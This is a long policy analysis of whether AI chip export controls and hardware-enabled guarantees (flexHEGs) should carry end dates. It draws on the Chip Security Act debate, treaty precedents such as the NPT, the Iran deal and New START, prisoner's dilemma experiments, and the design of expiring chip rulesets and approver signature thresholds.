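The companies that would have to carry out chip controls have been much more hostile to them than legislators have. Nvidia summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and the worry is that giving a government access to a chip would also create an opening for attackers.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which also opposes encryption backdoors, objected to the bill's 2025 version. It warned that attackers who learned to exploit a location mechanism might find out where American government and military chips are, or shut down the systems that run on them. It compared the mechanism to the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in access for law enforcement. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip the next year, and it never caught on. The Center also argued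 that location checks are easy to fool and hard to interpret, since a chip in Singapore might belong to Google or to a shell company training models for a Chinese owner. It expected the extra components and processing to slow each chip slightly, which would add up over a large cluster and might send buyers to Chinese suppliers.

Supporters replied to each point in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. They prefer the timed reply, which they say would locate a chip to within about 50 miles through a software update. The software could not read what a chip was computing or switch it off, and the company would keep the location data unless there was credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. They quote Nvidia's statement that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop". On lost sales, they argue that checks would let Washington allow more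 exports to trusted countries, because it would no longer have to choose between blocking whole regions and tolerating smuggling.

The reply is convincing on software checks of this kind, but it overstates what the bill does about kill switches. The Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the clause it cites only keeps the bill from directing the Commerce Department to require them. Companies still have reason to fear a later, stricter rule.

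None of these objections is about how long the control lasts. The Center does not ask for an end date in its critique, and neither do the trade groups in their complaints as the Action Fund reports them. A company might have asked for one in private. But these groups know how end dates work. The Center, for example, was also urging Congress to renew a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information before it expired in September 2025. The trade groups did make a demand about timing, but it was for years of further review before any requirement took effect.

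An end date would do little about the concerns they did raise. A security flaw in a chip's firmware would remain after the statute lapsed, and the Center itself worries that older chips would stay vulnerable after the rules had changed. A buyer that switches to a Chinese supplier in the first year will have built its software around those chips by the fifth. An end date might save some running costs, but the manufacturer would already have paid to design the mechanism.

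Some forms of expiry would make things worse for owners. The Center criticises a proposal from RAND, a research organisation, for chips that lose processing power unless their users periodically renew a licence.

Nvidia's later behaviour also suggests that duration was not its main concern. In November 2026, after opposing mandatory mechanisms, it said it would require overseas cloud firms to run Fleet Intelligence, a tracking tool that checks location and that Nvidia designed and controls. Congress also made a concession on substance when the June amendment dropped a planned study that the Center had seen as a path to a kill switch.

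### How far this carries over to chips

Participants in Underhill and Ayres's experiment spent about fifteen minutes on a survey about a law they had never seen before. Chip controls directly affect only a few firms, which employ lawyers and lobbyists who will read the whole text and know how often Congress renews security powers. If doubt that a law will expire makes an end date less appealing, as it may have among conservatives in the experiment, an end date should appeal less to these firms than to the public.

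They can also put a price on it. Suppose a control costs a firm the same amount every year, and the firm discounts future costs at 10% a year. Let *p* be the chance that Congress renews the control at each five-year deadline, and *d* the value today of a dollar due in five years, which is about 0.62. Compared with a permanent control, the end date cuts the expected cost by

1 − (1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

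If the chance of renewal is 50%, the end date removes 45% of the control's cost to a firm, and the firm might concede a lot for it. If the chance is 90%, about the renewal rate of section 215, the end date removes only 14%. The firm would then do better to give up the end date in exchange for any change that cut the control's cost by a fifth, such as replacing a hardware check with a software one.

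Shorter sunset clauses reduce the expected cost of controls more. A one-year clause that Congress renews 90% of the time halves that cost. But if annual renewal becomes a formality, as it did for export control, and the renewal rate rises to 98%, the saving falls to about 17%.

How much an end date helps a chip's owner depends on when the chip was bought. If a data centre replaces its chips every five years, a five-year end date makes no difference to a chip bought on the day the law takes effect. A chip bought at the start of the fourth year would have three years free of the control if the law lapsed, provided that somebody also switched off the checks. Most owners would benefit more from a right to have the checks removed from a chip that has passed them for two years than from an end date.

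An end date is also worth more to a firm that can influence renewal. Nvidia could campaign against the control at every deadline, while a data centre in Malaysia would have to rely on others. This lobbying may be useful to regulators as well as firms. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* describes a model in which temporary laws lead lobbies to reveal information that legislators can use when deciding whether to extend them. Chipmakers who wanted a location rule to lapse would have to show what it had cost them, and Congress currently knows little about those costs.

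However, uncertainty about renewal can discourage investment. Underhill and Ayres cite research on American tax credits for renewable energy, where repeated expiry dates may have deterred the long-term projects that the credits were meant to encourage. Chipmakers also plan their products years ahead. If a rule might end in five years, a manufacturer has good reason to comply as cheaply as it can rather than build a secure mechanism into its next generation of chips. Supporters who agree to an end date to win acceptance for a control could end up with a weaker control and still not win that acceptance.

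All of this is inferred from other settings. A simple direct test would be to randomly offer data-centre operators one of three versions of the same location check, with no end date, a five-year end date that Congress could renew, or a five-year end date with no renewal, and ask how large a discount on the chips they would want in return. If operators wanted similar discounts for the first two versions, a renewable end date would make them little more willing to accept the check.

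## Do states accept limits more readily when the limits expire, and do they keep to them?

Firms and voters have to live with a chip control once a government imposes it, but a state can refuse or leave an international limit, and no court can force it to stay. An agreement on AI chips between the United States and China would need both governments to sign and then comply for years. An end date could make them more willing to sign, but it could also make the agreement harder to keep.

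### Why states put end dates in treaties

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, argues in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) that states put end dates in treaties because the future is uncertain. When states sign an agreement, they know roughly how it divides the gains today, but not how it will divide them in ten years, after prices, technologies and governments have changed. A state that fears that its share will shrink may refuse to sign. A fixed term limits its losses and lets all parties renegotiate once they know more. Koremenos treats the end date as a form of insurance, which states should want more when the future is harder to predict.

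The main example in Koremenos (2019), *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, is coffee. In 1962 exporting countries wanted quotas to keep the price up, but they could not agree on how to share them. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African producers were growing fast and expected to deserve larger shares later. A limited term with renegotiation at the end settled the dispute, because each state could accept the quotas for a few years. Koremenos reports that Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 one. Each agreement was short, but the cooperation lasted about 25 years. She also thinks it quite likely that the United States would have stayed out of a coffee agreement with no end date.

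To test the idea more widely, she drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, where states register their treaties. The agreements date from 1925 to 2004 and deal with economics, the environment, human rights and security. One set of coders judged how uncertain the future benefits were and another recorded the terms, so that neither task would influence the other. About 60% of the agreements involved high uncertainty, and these were more likely to have an end date. Her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016) reports that over 80% of the economic agreements in the sample and just over half of the environmental ones have an end date.

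End dates also seem to speed up bargaining. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. A state bargains harder over terms that will bind it permanently. But negotiators may also use permanent terms for the subjects that are hardest to settle, in which case end dates explain less of the difference.

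All this evidence comes from agreements that states concluded. It shows that states choose end dates in the situations where Koremenos expects them to, but it can't show how many negotiations failed for lack of an end date, or because one side thought a temporary limit worthless. The argument still fits AI chips unusually well, because neither the United States nor China knows how much computation dangerous AI will need in ten years, or which of them a fixed limit would hurt more.

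Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, a survey of treaty exits and escape clauses, explains that an easy way out encourages more states to join and lets them accept deeper commitments. But after signing, a state that fears its partners will quit has less reason to spend money on complying. Under a chip agreement, complying could mean building inspection agencies or redesigning chips, and that spending makes little sense for a limit that may end in three years.

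### Twenty-five years, then forever

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best-known security treaty that began with a limited term. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons for now, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, and all other members give them up. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. Italy and West Germany were among the states that objected, because they would be giving up the bomb without knowing whether their neighbours would do the same or whether American protection would last. The parties were still bargaining over the treaty's duration six years after talks began, according to *The Continent of International Law*.

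They compromised on a first term of 25 years from the treaty's entry into force in 1970. *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (Selezneva, 2025) describes how a conference would then decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or "for an additional fixed period or periods". Ending it was not an option. In the run-up to 1995, some developing countries claimed that the treaty would expire automatically. The American diplomat Graham answered in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* that neither its text nor its negotiating history supported this claim. The end of the first term was therefore mainly a deadline for deciding how long the treaty would continue.

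That date still gave the weaker parties something to bargain with. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, many states without nuclear weapons hesitated over indefinite extension because they saw the periodic decision and the five-yearly reviews as their only leverage over the nuclear powers. The nuclear powers made several concessions just before the conference opened on 17 April 1995. In March they agreed to a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. On 11 April the UN Security Council adopted a resolution updating the nuclear powers' promises to help any non-nuclear member that came under nuclear attack.

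About 80 of the 116 states that spoke in the general debate backed indefinite extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in some form, and ten opposed it (Rauf and Johnson 1995). A majority vote would have been enough, but the parties preferred consensus, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*. Before the conference, observers had expected either an indefinite extension by vote or a rolling 25-year extension by consensus, the Acronym Institute reports. Instead, the parties adopted the indefinite extension without a vote, in return for a stronger review process, a set of disarmament goals, and a resolution on the Middle East that the Arab states, led by Egypt, had made a condition of their agreement. The decisions kept the five-yearly conferences and added preparatory meetings in each of the three years before them (text reproduced by the Nuclear Threat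 Initiative).

The promises fared worse than the treaty. Negotiators finished a ban on nuclear tests in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. States have not agreed on a fissile material ban or established a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. Du Preez, in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, writes that the parties were at least as divided after 26 years as they were in 1995. Once the treaty became permanent, the non-nuclear states could complain at reviews but could no longer threaten to let it expire.

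The limited term therefore helped states accept a limit they distrusted, and they later made it permanent. But they could use their leverage only once. States that buy AI chips but don't make them would be in a similar position in any global agreement on chips, and would do better with a recurring decision on whether to extend it than with a single, final one.

### The Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) set end dates for many of its limits, but not for Iran's promise never to build a bomb. For ten years, Iran could run only about 5,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. For 15 years, it could not enrich uranium above 3.67%, far below weapons grade, or hold more than 300 kilograms of it. Inspectors would watch its centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its uranium mines for 25.

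Iran probably would not have accepted most of these limits permanently, since it insisted on a right to enrich uranium. But the expiry dates were also a main reason the deal's opponents rejected it. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the US Congress in March 2015 that ten years was almost nothing in the life of a nation, and that Iran could lawfully build a large enrichment industry once the limits ended. In January 2018 Donald Trump demanded limits with no expiry date as a condition for staying in the deal. He withdrew the United States that May and reimposed American sanctions. He also had other complaints, including Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region, so the expiry dates alone may not explain the withdrawal.

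Here the end dates made the limits easier to accept for the state they restricted, but harder to accept for the states that wanted them. Chip controls could face the same problem. A five-year limit on large clusters might reassure Beijing but lose votes in the US Senate, where opponents could call it a plan to let China catch up by a set date.

The Iran nuclear deal is weaker evidence on whether states cheat as an end date nears, because it broke down long before most of its limits were due to expire. International inspectors repeatedly found Iran within the main limits until Trump withdrew, and Iran kept to them for about another year. It then breached them step by step, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites in June 2025.

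One expiry date did change behaviour as it approached, though it applied to a penalty rather than a limit. Any member of the Iran nuclear deal could restore the UN's old sanctions on Iran through a procedure called snapback, but this power would lapse on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day procedure on 28 August, and the sanctions returned in late September. Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid. If the power had not been due to lapse, the Europeans could have kept negotiating and still had the option of using it later.

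### New START and the treaties meant to last

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It took effect in 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five more, which the two governments used in 2021. Each side could deploy at most 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and could inspect the other's bases.

Verification broke down well before the treaty ended. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits. Vladimir Putin blamed Western support for Ukraine. The US State Department later judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024. The treaty still had three years to run when Russia suspended its participation, and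 Russia gave the war as its reason, so the approaching expiry was not the cause.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump at first sounded receptive, but no formal agreement followed. When the treaty expired, he called for a new and better one, and Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Neither side was still required to exchange data, so each had to rely mainly on its own satellites and spies to check the other's compliance.

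Treaties without a time limit have ended too. In 1972 Washington and Moscow signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences and had no end date. On the same day they signed a five-year interim agreement on missile launchers.

| Agreement | Planned length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 on six months' notice |
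| Interim Agreement on launchers (1972) | 5 years | Expired in 1977, and both sides said they would keep to its limits |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles (1987) | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it |
| START I (signed 1991) | 15 years from 1994 | Expired in 2009, 14 months before New START took effect |
| New START (signed 2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | Expired in 2026 without a successor |

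The two treaties of unlimited duration each lasted about 30 years, twice as long as either START treaty, but two cases are weak evidence. Both let a party leave over "extraordinary events", the same ground as in MIRI's draft treaty, and let that party judge whether such events had occurred. George W. Bush used the clause to leave the ABM Treaty because he wanted to build defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran.

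A state can still leave a permanent treaty at a time it chooses, and the others then have a few months to adjust. If the treaty has an end date, everyone knows it years ahead and can either negotiate a replacement or prepare to build. Washington and Moscow did not rush to build beyond the old limits when these lapsed in 1977, and in 2009 they again pledged restraint while they finished New START. Expiry need not start an arms race if both governments expect another agreement.

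### China and the H20

China's complaints about American chips are the closest thing to direct evidence of what it would accept. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under US export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of any.

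Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, above all for government work. In September, according to press reports, they told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. Trump allowed sales of the stronger H200 that December. According to press reports, Chinese customs officers were blocking the chip in January 2026, but some large firms received approval to buy it later that month. Beijing has rationed purchases of American chips case by case.

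The regulator publicly complained that a foreign government or company might be able to find or disable chips inside China. It did not mention how long a tracking requirement would last. An end date in American law would do little to address the complaint, since Congress would decide whether to renew the requirement and China would have no say.

Beijing also has motives other than security. It wants Chinese firms to buy from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, and a warning about backdoors encourages that. Access to the H20 was also leverage in wider trade talks. So the episode doesn't show how sincere the fear was, let alone whether China would reject a control that it helped to run.

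Beijing might see a shared system differently. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival blocs might each supply a security processor for the same device. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed, so neither bloc would have to trust the other's chip. That would address foreign control directly. Once China shared control, it might begin to care how long a rule lasted, for Koremenos's reason, since a rule that suited both sides in 2027 might favour the United States by 2032.

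### What a known end date does to compliance

Game theorists have long argued that a known end date can destroy cooperation from the start. The argument uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. Both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each gains by cheating, whatever the other does, so selfish players cheat in a single round.

If two players play many rounds with no known end, cooperation can survive, because a player who cheats now may lose the other's cooperation later. If both know there will be exactly ten rounds, both cheat in the tenth because there is no later cooperation to lose. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning carries back to the first. By this logic, a ten-year arms limit with a firm end would fail in its first year.

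Real people don't behave quite like this. The economist Pedro Dal Bó tested the argument in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) by having students play prisoner's dilemmas for money. In some sessions, a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued, with a chance of one half or three quarters, so games lasted two or four rounds on average. In others, players knew they would play exactly two or four rounds. The main difference was therefore whether players knew which round was the last.

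Players cooperated more when they didn't know when the game would end. With a three-quarters chance of another round, they cooperated in a little under 40% of their choices, against roughly 10% in single-round games. They cooperated less in games with a known end than in games of the same average length that ended at random, but the difference came mostly near the end. Players did cooperate in the early rounds of the four-round games, and cooperation fell to about the level of a single-round game only by the last round.

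Later work mostly supports this. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, pooled data from many such experiments and ran new ones. Players began cheating earlier as they gained experience, but the change was so slow that much of the cooperation survived in long games. A theoretical result by Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) helps explain why. If each player thinks there is even a small chance that the other is a sincere cooperator, cooperating until close to the end can be in their interest.

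It is unclear how far these results apply to governments. The students play for a few dollars and never meet again, while the United States and China also trade, quarrel over Taiwan and expect to deal with each other for decades. Renewal matters even more, because a five-year limit that both sides expect to renew resembles Dal Bó's games of random length, where there was always a chance of another round. The coffee agreements Koremenos studied worked this way, though the 1962 agreement, taken alone, would have looked like a game with a known end.

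The length of a "round" in a treaty depends on how quickly each side can detect cheating and respond. If inspectors need three months to find a secret data centre, a five-year agreement has about 20 rounds, and nothing deters cheating in the last three months. If they need two years, that final period grows to two years, or 40% of the agreement.

### A condition for stable cooperation

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, who designed the flexHEG, a sealed enclosure for AI chips, imagine states giving temporary guarantees that they will not build models more capable than existing ones (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025). In a companion report, Aarne and Petrie model when two powers that have already signed an AI agreement would keep to it. Each can comply or secretly break the agreement, and once one side detects a violation, both abandon the limits and race.

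They set the value of continued cooperation at 1. *U(W)* is the value of winning the race, measured on the same scale. *P(doom)* is the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as losing control of AI systems. *P(W|D)* is the chance that a state wins the race if it breaks the agreement first. Losing counts as zero, and so does catastrophe. Keeping to the agreement is then the better choice for each side, as long as the other keeps to it, when

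*U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) × *P(W|D)* < 1.

The left side is what a state can expect from breaking the agreement first. The game is a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if confident that the other will, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does. A known last round doesn't by itself make cooperation break down in a stag hunt.

Aarne and Petrie suppose, for example, that winning is worth 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1. They chose 1.5 as a middle figure. A state that valued every additional resource equally might put victory at between 2 and 10, and one content with its present position would put it near 1. They base the risk on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They assume that an unrestricted race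 would be more dangerous than that.

With those figures, breaking the agreement is worth 1.35 × *P(W|D)*. Cooperation is therefore stable while the first defector's chance of winning is below 1/1.35, or about 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection would keep that chance close to 0.5, because the other side would respond before the defector had built much of a lead. The chance would be higher if the chips themselves enforced the rules, since a state that got around the enforcement could race while its rival's chips were still restricted.

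The result depends a good deal on how much states want to win. If victory is worth 2, the limit on the defector's odds of winning falls from 0.74 to about 0.56, while a higher *P(doom)* raises it. Aarne and Petrie write that cooperation is stable whatever the defector's odds if *P(doom)* exceeds 1/*U(W)*, where *U(W)* is the value of victory, but their inequality implies 1 − 1/*U(W)*. If victory is worth 1.5, *P(doom)* has to exceed one third, not two thirds, so at that value their model supports cooperation in more cases than they claim.

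### If both sides expect a race at expiry

The model has no end date, since cooperation is worth 1 for as long as nobody cheats. The calculations below, which are not Aarne and Petrie's, extend the model to agreements that expire.

Suppose both sides are sure that the limits will end and that an even race will follow. Each then has a 50% chance of winning, so keeping to the agreement until it expires yields 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675 instead of the earlier 1. Breaking it first still yields 1.35 × *P(W|D)*. Cooperation is stable only if the first defector's chance of winning is below 0.675/1.35 = 0.5, so any advantage from moving first is enough to tempt a state to defect.

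If the parties are as likely to renew as not, waiting is worth about 0.84, halfway between 0.675 and 1, and the limit rises to about 0.62. With these figures, the limit is 0.5 + 0.24*q* when the chance of renewal is *q*.

| Chance of renewal | Value of keeping to the agreement | Cooperation is stable if a first defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.675 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.76 | 0.56 |
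| 50% | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 75% | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Certain | 1 | 0.74 |

A sunset barely weakens an agreement if everyone expects the parties to renew it. But a 90% chance of renewal also made an end date nearly worthless to a firm weighing the cost of a chip control. A more credible end date is worth more to a reluctant state at signing, but it also tempts both sides more to break the agreement before it ends. For a flexHEG, the chance of renewal would depend partly on how many of the states that can sign changes to its rules must sign an extension.

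The even limit of 0.5 doesn't show how leaders and followers differ. If a race is certain when the agreement expires, a state does better to break the agreement early whenever that improves its chance of winning. A country that is ahead but expects its rival to catch up therefore has a reason to break out early, while its rival has a reason to comply until the last day. American critics of the Iran deal feared that Iran would wait in this way, obeying the limits and then benefiting when they ended. If an agreement limiting AI chips had a fixed end date, the leading country might be more likely to break it than the country catching up.

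The extension leaves out the value of the years before expiry, when the limits keep both sides out of a race. If those years make up a fifth of the total value of continued cooperation, the limit with no hope of renewal rises from 0.5 to about 0.55. The correction shrinks as the end date approaches, so an agreement that is safe at first could become unsafe in its final year.

Research during the agreement might also make the eventual race less dangerous. Suppose a race today has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, and research would cut that to 10% by the time the agreement expires. Racing now is worth 0.75 times the chance of winning, and waiting for the later race is worth 0.675. The limit then rises to 0.9, even though both sides know that the agreement will end. If the research achieved nothing, the limit would be back at 0.5, however dangerous the race. In this model, a temporary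 agreement holds together because of the difference between racing now and racing later, so what the parties do with the time matters a great deal.

Some of Aarne and Petrie's simplifications tend to make their results too optimistic. Their model counts losing to a rival and perishing with it as equally bad, both worth zero, though they admit that a state would probably rather lose. If losing were worth 0.3, their original limit would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68. They also treat every violation as total and assume that the agreement then collapses. In practice, a government might refuse one inspection or run one suspicious experiment, and the other would have to decide how seriously to take it. Their numbers for the value of victory are guesses, as they more or less say, and nobody has asked officials in either country what value they would give it.

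The extension errs in the other direction by assuming that expiry leads to a race. No race followed the 1977 expiry, but both sides were then negotiating a successor agreement, whereas in February 2026 the United States and Russia had no formal talks under way on a replacement for New START. Parties to a chip agreement with an end date would benefit from settling renewal while more time remains than they would need to catch each other cheating.

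## Can chips carry a lasting control system whose rules expire?

Under the flexHEG proposal, governments would renew a rule by signing a piece of software, and the chips would keep running or stop depending on whether the signatures had arrived. The sealed enclosure would stay in place for the life of the chip, but each ruleset might last only a few months. Whether a ruleset's expiry would free the owner from the controls depends on what the chip does at that point.

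### How a ruleset renews and expires

Aarne and Petrie describe a basic scheme. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the public keys of a few approvers in the guarantee processor, which uses them to check that signatures are genuine. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs. Updates then work as follows:

1. All the approvers sign each new ruleset. The processor rejects an update if any signature is missing.
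2. The ruleset specifies its own update lifetime, for example three months, which the processor measures with an onboard clock.
3. The owner installs the next ruleset before that lifetime runs out.
4. If the approvers can't agree on a new ruleset, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can sign an extension of the current one.
5. If neither a new ruleset nor an extension arrives in time, the chip locks down. In a gentler version, it reverts to a baseline ruleset, a fallback set of permitted computations.

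The scheme needs a deadline because owners could otherwise decline to install rules they dislike. Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that voluntary updates are enough if a chip only has to report which rules it follows, because the report would reveal outdated rules. Voluntary updates are not enough if the chip has to enforce the rules.

With a three-month lifetime, an owner can put off a new rule for up to three months. A shorter lifetime reduces that delay but makes more work for operators, especially at sites that keep their chips off the internet for security. Those sites could bring in the signed file by hand or over a one-way data link. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of about a month for the earliest versions, so that engineers could fix bugs quickly, and longer ones once the firmware is stable.

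### Expiry that works against the owner

When a flexHEG ruleset lapses, the owner can no longer use the chip, whereas a sunset clause usually frees people from the rule that expires.

Designers have a practical reason to make chips stop unless their permission is renewed, because an owner controls what information reaches a chip and could block a signal telling it to stop. Blocking messages would not keep a chip running if it needed fresh permission to continue. Petrie and colleagues therefore call an expiring licence the only reliable way to build a remote off switch.

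Shorter lifetimes therefore make the control stronger. If updates last one month, the approvers get a monthly chance to shut down a firm's chips, whereas a one-year sunset clause gives the firm a yearly chance to escape a law. The burden of getting people to act also shifts to the regulated party. Opponents of an expiring law only have to block its renewal, but the owner of a flexHEG chip needs the approvers' signatures.

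Owners of these chips would also want a renewal rate very close to 100%, whereas firms that want a law to lapse hope for a low one. With three-month lifetimes, a chip needs 20 renewals in five years. If each has a 99% chance of arriving on time, the chip has an 82% chance of running for the whole period without a lapse. That chance falls to 36% if the renewal rate is 95%, and to 12% if it is 90%, the rate that made a five-year sunset clause almost worthless to a firm. One-month lifetimes require 60 renewals, so a 99% rate gives the chip a 55% chance.

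Petrie and colleagues also describe using the same hardware for binding commitments, in which an owner locks its own chips to a ruleset for a fixed time. The owner cannot undo the lock early, other parties can verify it, and the restriction ends when the time is up. Two states could exchange such commitments without giving a third party the power to make rules.

Each state could renew its commitment well before it expired, so that a failure to renew would warn the other. If both made one-year commitments and renewed them every six months, each would have at least six months' notice before the other's commitment ended. Petrie and colleagues suggest that states could also take turns locking a fraction of their chips at a time, so that neither had to lock all of its chips first.

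### Three approvers who disagree

Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and a bloc of smaller states that signs as one. The current ruleset caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations and expires on 31 March. The United States wants a lower cap, China wants to keep the current one, and the bloc will agree to a lower cap only in return for access to the leading AI models. They cannot agree on a new ruleset, so what happens next depends on how many signatures an extension needs.

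If an extension needs all three signatures, any one approver can stop every chip in the system. A threat to do so is most believable from the approver that would lose least. The bloc owns few AI chips, so it could hold out longer than either of the others. Aarne and Petrie worry most about an approver that has secretly found a way round the restrictions on its own chips. It could refuse to sign and shut down its rivals' chips while its own data centres kept working.

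If two signatures are enough, the United States and China can extend the ruleset without the bloc. But any two approvers can also refuse together and make demands of the third. They might not even have to let their own chips lock down. A signed extension is a file, so the United States and China could sign one, install it at home and withhold it from the bloc, whose chips would then lock down. To prevent this, designers would need a way to make every extension public.

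If one signature is enough, no party can force concessions from the others by refusing to sign. But China can then extend the old cap every three months for as long as it likes, and the others have little to bargain with. It could also agree to a lower cap and then cheat by secretly signing an extension of the old ruleset and using it in a hidden data centre. The chips there would have no way to detect that a newer ruleset existed.

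| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers who can keep the old rules going | Approvers who can force a lockdown | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | All three together | Any one | One state holds the others hostage |
| Two | Any two | Any two | Two states gang up on the third |
| One | Any one | All three together | One state keeps old rules alive, perhaps in secret |

No signature threshold removes both dangers. If an extension needs *k* signatures from *n* approvers, then *k* approvers can keep the old rules going, and *n* − *k* + 1 can force a lockdown by refusing to sign. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so making either outcome harder makes the other easier.

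Aarne and Petrie offer two partial remedies for secret extensions. Chips could prove remotely which version they are running and refuse to go back to an older one, but a government could move some chips to a secret site and claim they were lost in transit. Each approver could also keep its signing key inside a tamper-proof processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting updates. They leave the details of that idea to later research.

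Requiring unanimity for new rulesets also causes problems. The approver least worried about risk decides how strict the rules can be, and a state that had bypassed the restrictions on its own chips could veto the update that would fix the flaw. Aarne and Petrie write that even the possibility of being the only side still bound by the rules could make such an agreement unacceptable to major states. But if two of three approvers could adopt new rules, they could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly the third used. Aarne and Petrie expect powerful states to insist on a veto for that reason.

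A more promising compromise is to require different majorities for different changes. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a set range. For example, the three approvers might agree unanimously that the cap must lie between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, then let any two of them move it within those limits. They could then lower the cap as algorithms improved without renegotiating the whole agreement.

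### A guaranteed minimum

A lapse is less drastic if chips have a baseline ruleset, a permanently approved version they can always revert to. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed this in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024) to address the fear that compulsory updates would force owners to accept ever more intrusive rules. The baseline might limit only the size of a cluster. The 2025 reports compare it to a bill of rights because it guarantees certain computations that no later ruleset can take away.

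The baseline could permit any computation on chips that had verified they were in a small group with only a slow connection to the outside world. Or it could permit particular jobs that the authorities had permanently approved, such as running a model they judged safe or a common scientific simulation. Under the second approach, a data centre that rents out approved models could carry on almost as normal after a lapse, while a company training a new model would have to stop.

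Such a baseline might make the extension procedure unnecessary, since a deadlock would no longer switch everything off. A state that disliked a new ruleset could also fall back on the baseline, so it might agree to join without a veto. Aarne and Petrie still expect major states to reject any arrangement that could keep them out of leading AI research indefinitely.

The permanence that protects owners also makes a baseline hard to repair. If engineers found a loophole in it, they couldn't force owners to install a correction. It is also hard to decide how much a baseline should allow. Petrie and Aarne observe that a generous baseline would leave little for the rules to govern, and a strict one would be almost the same as having none. Petrie and colleagues add that the authorities might permanently approve a model and discover years later how dangerous it was. A cluster too small to be dangerous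 today may also become dangerous as algorithms improve, and the owner would still have a right to run it. Aarne and Petrie think early flexHEGs would probably have to do without a baseline, though engineers could perhaps add one later.

A softer default on lapse can be revocable. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) proposes that chips check in periodically with a licensing or oversight authority. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some capabilities but would not shut down immediately, so its owner could keep essential services running while fixing the problem. Unlike a baseline, this protects owners only while the authority keeps the penalty mild.

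### Limits on future rules, and rules that only loosen

The approvers could also restrict what later rulesets may contain. A state would worry less about being outvoted if the chips could reject any rule aimed at it. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would work in practice, because a chip can only apply a precise technical test. A treaty clause such as "no rule may disadvantage a particular state" would be very hard to write as a program. For example, a rule that slowed one type of chip might look neutral but affect almost only one country.

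The limits would also have to be in a part of the system that no update could alter. Under Petrie and Aarne's scheme, an update can change who approves later updates and how many signatures they need. If an update could also change the limits, a majority could remove them and then pass the rule they prohibited. But if nothing can alter the limits, a mistake in them is as hard to correct as a mistake in the baseline.

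A ratchet is a simpler limit that allows the rules only to become looser. It needs hardly any extra machinery. If chips don't force owners to update, owners will install only the updates that give them more freedom, so a later government could not use an update to make the chips report on their users.

The drawback is that regulators could not tighten a rule after discovering a new danger or add a new kind of check. They also could not make owners fix a security flaw, even one that let through everything the ruleset was supposed to block.

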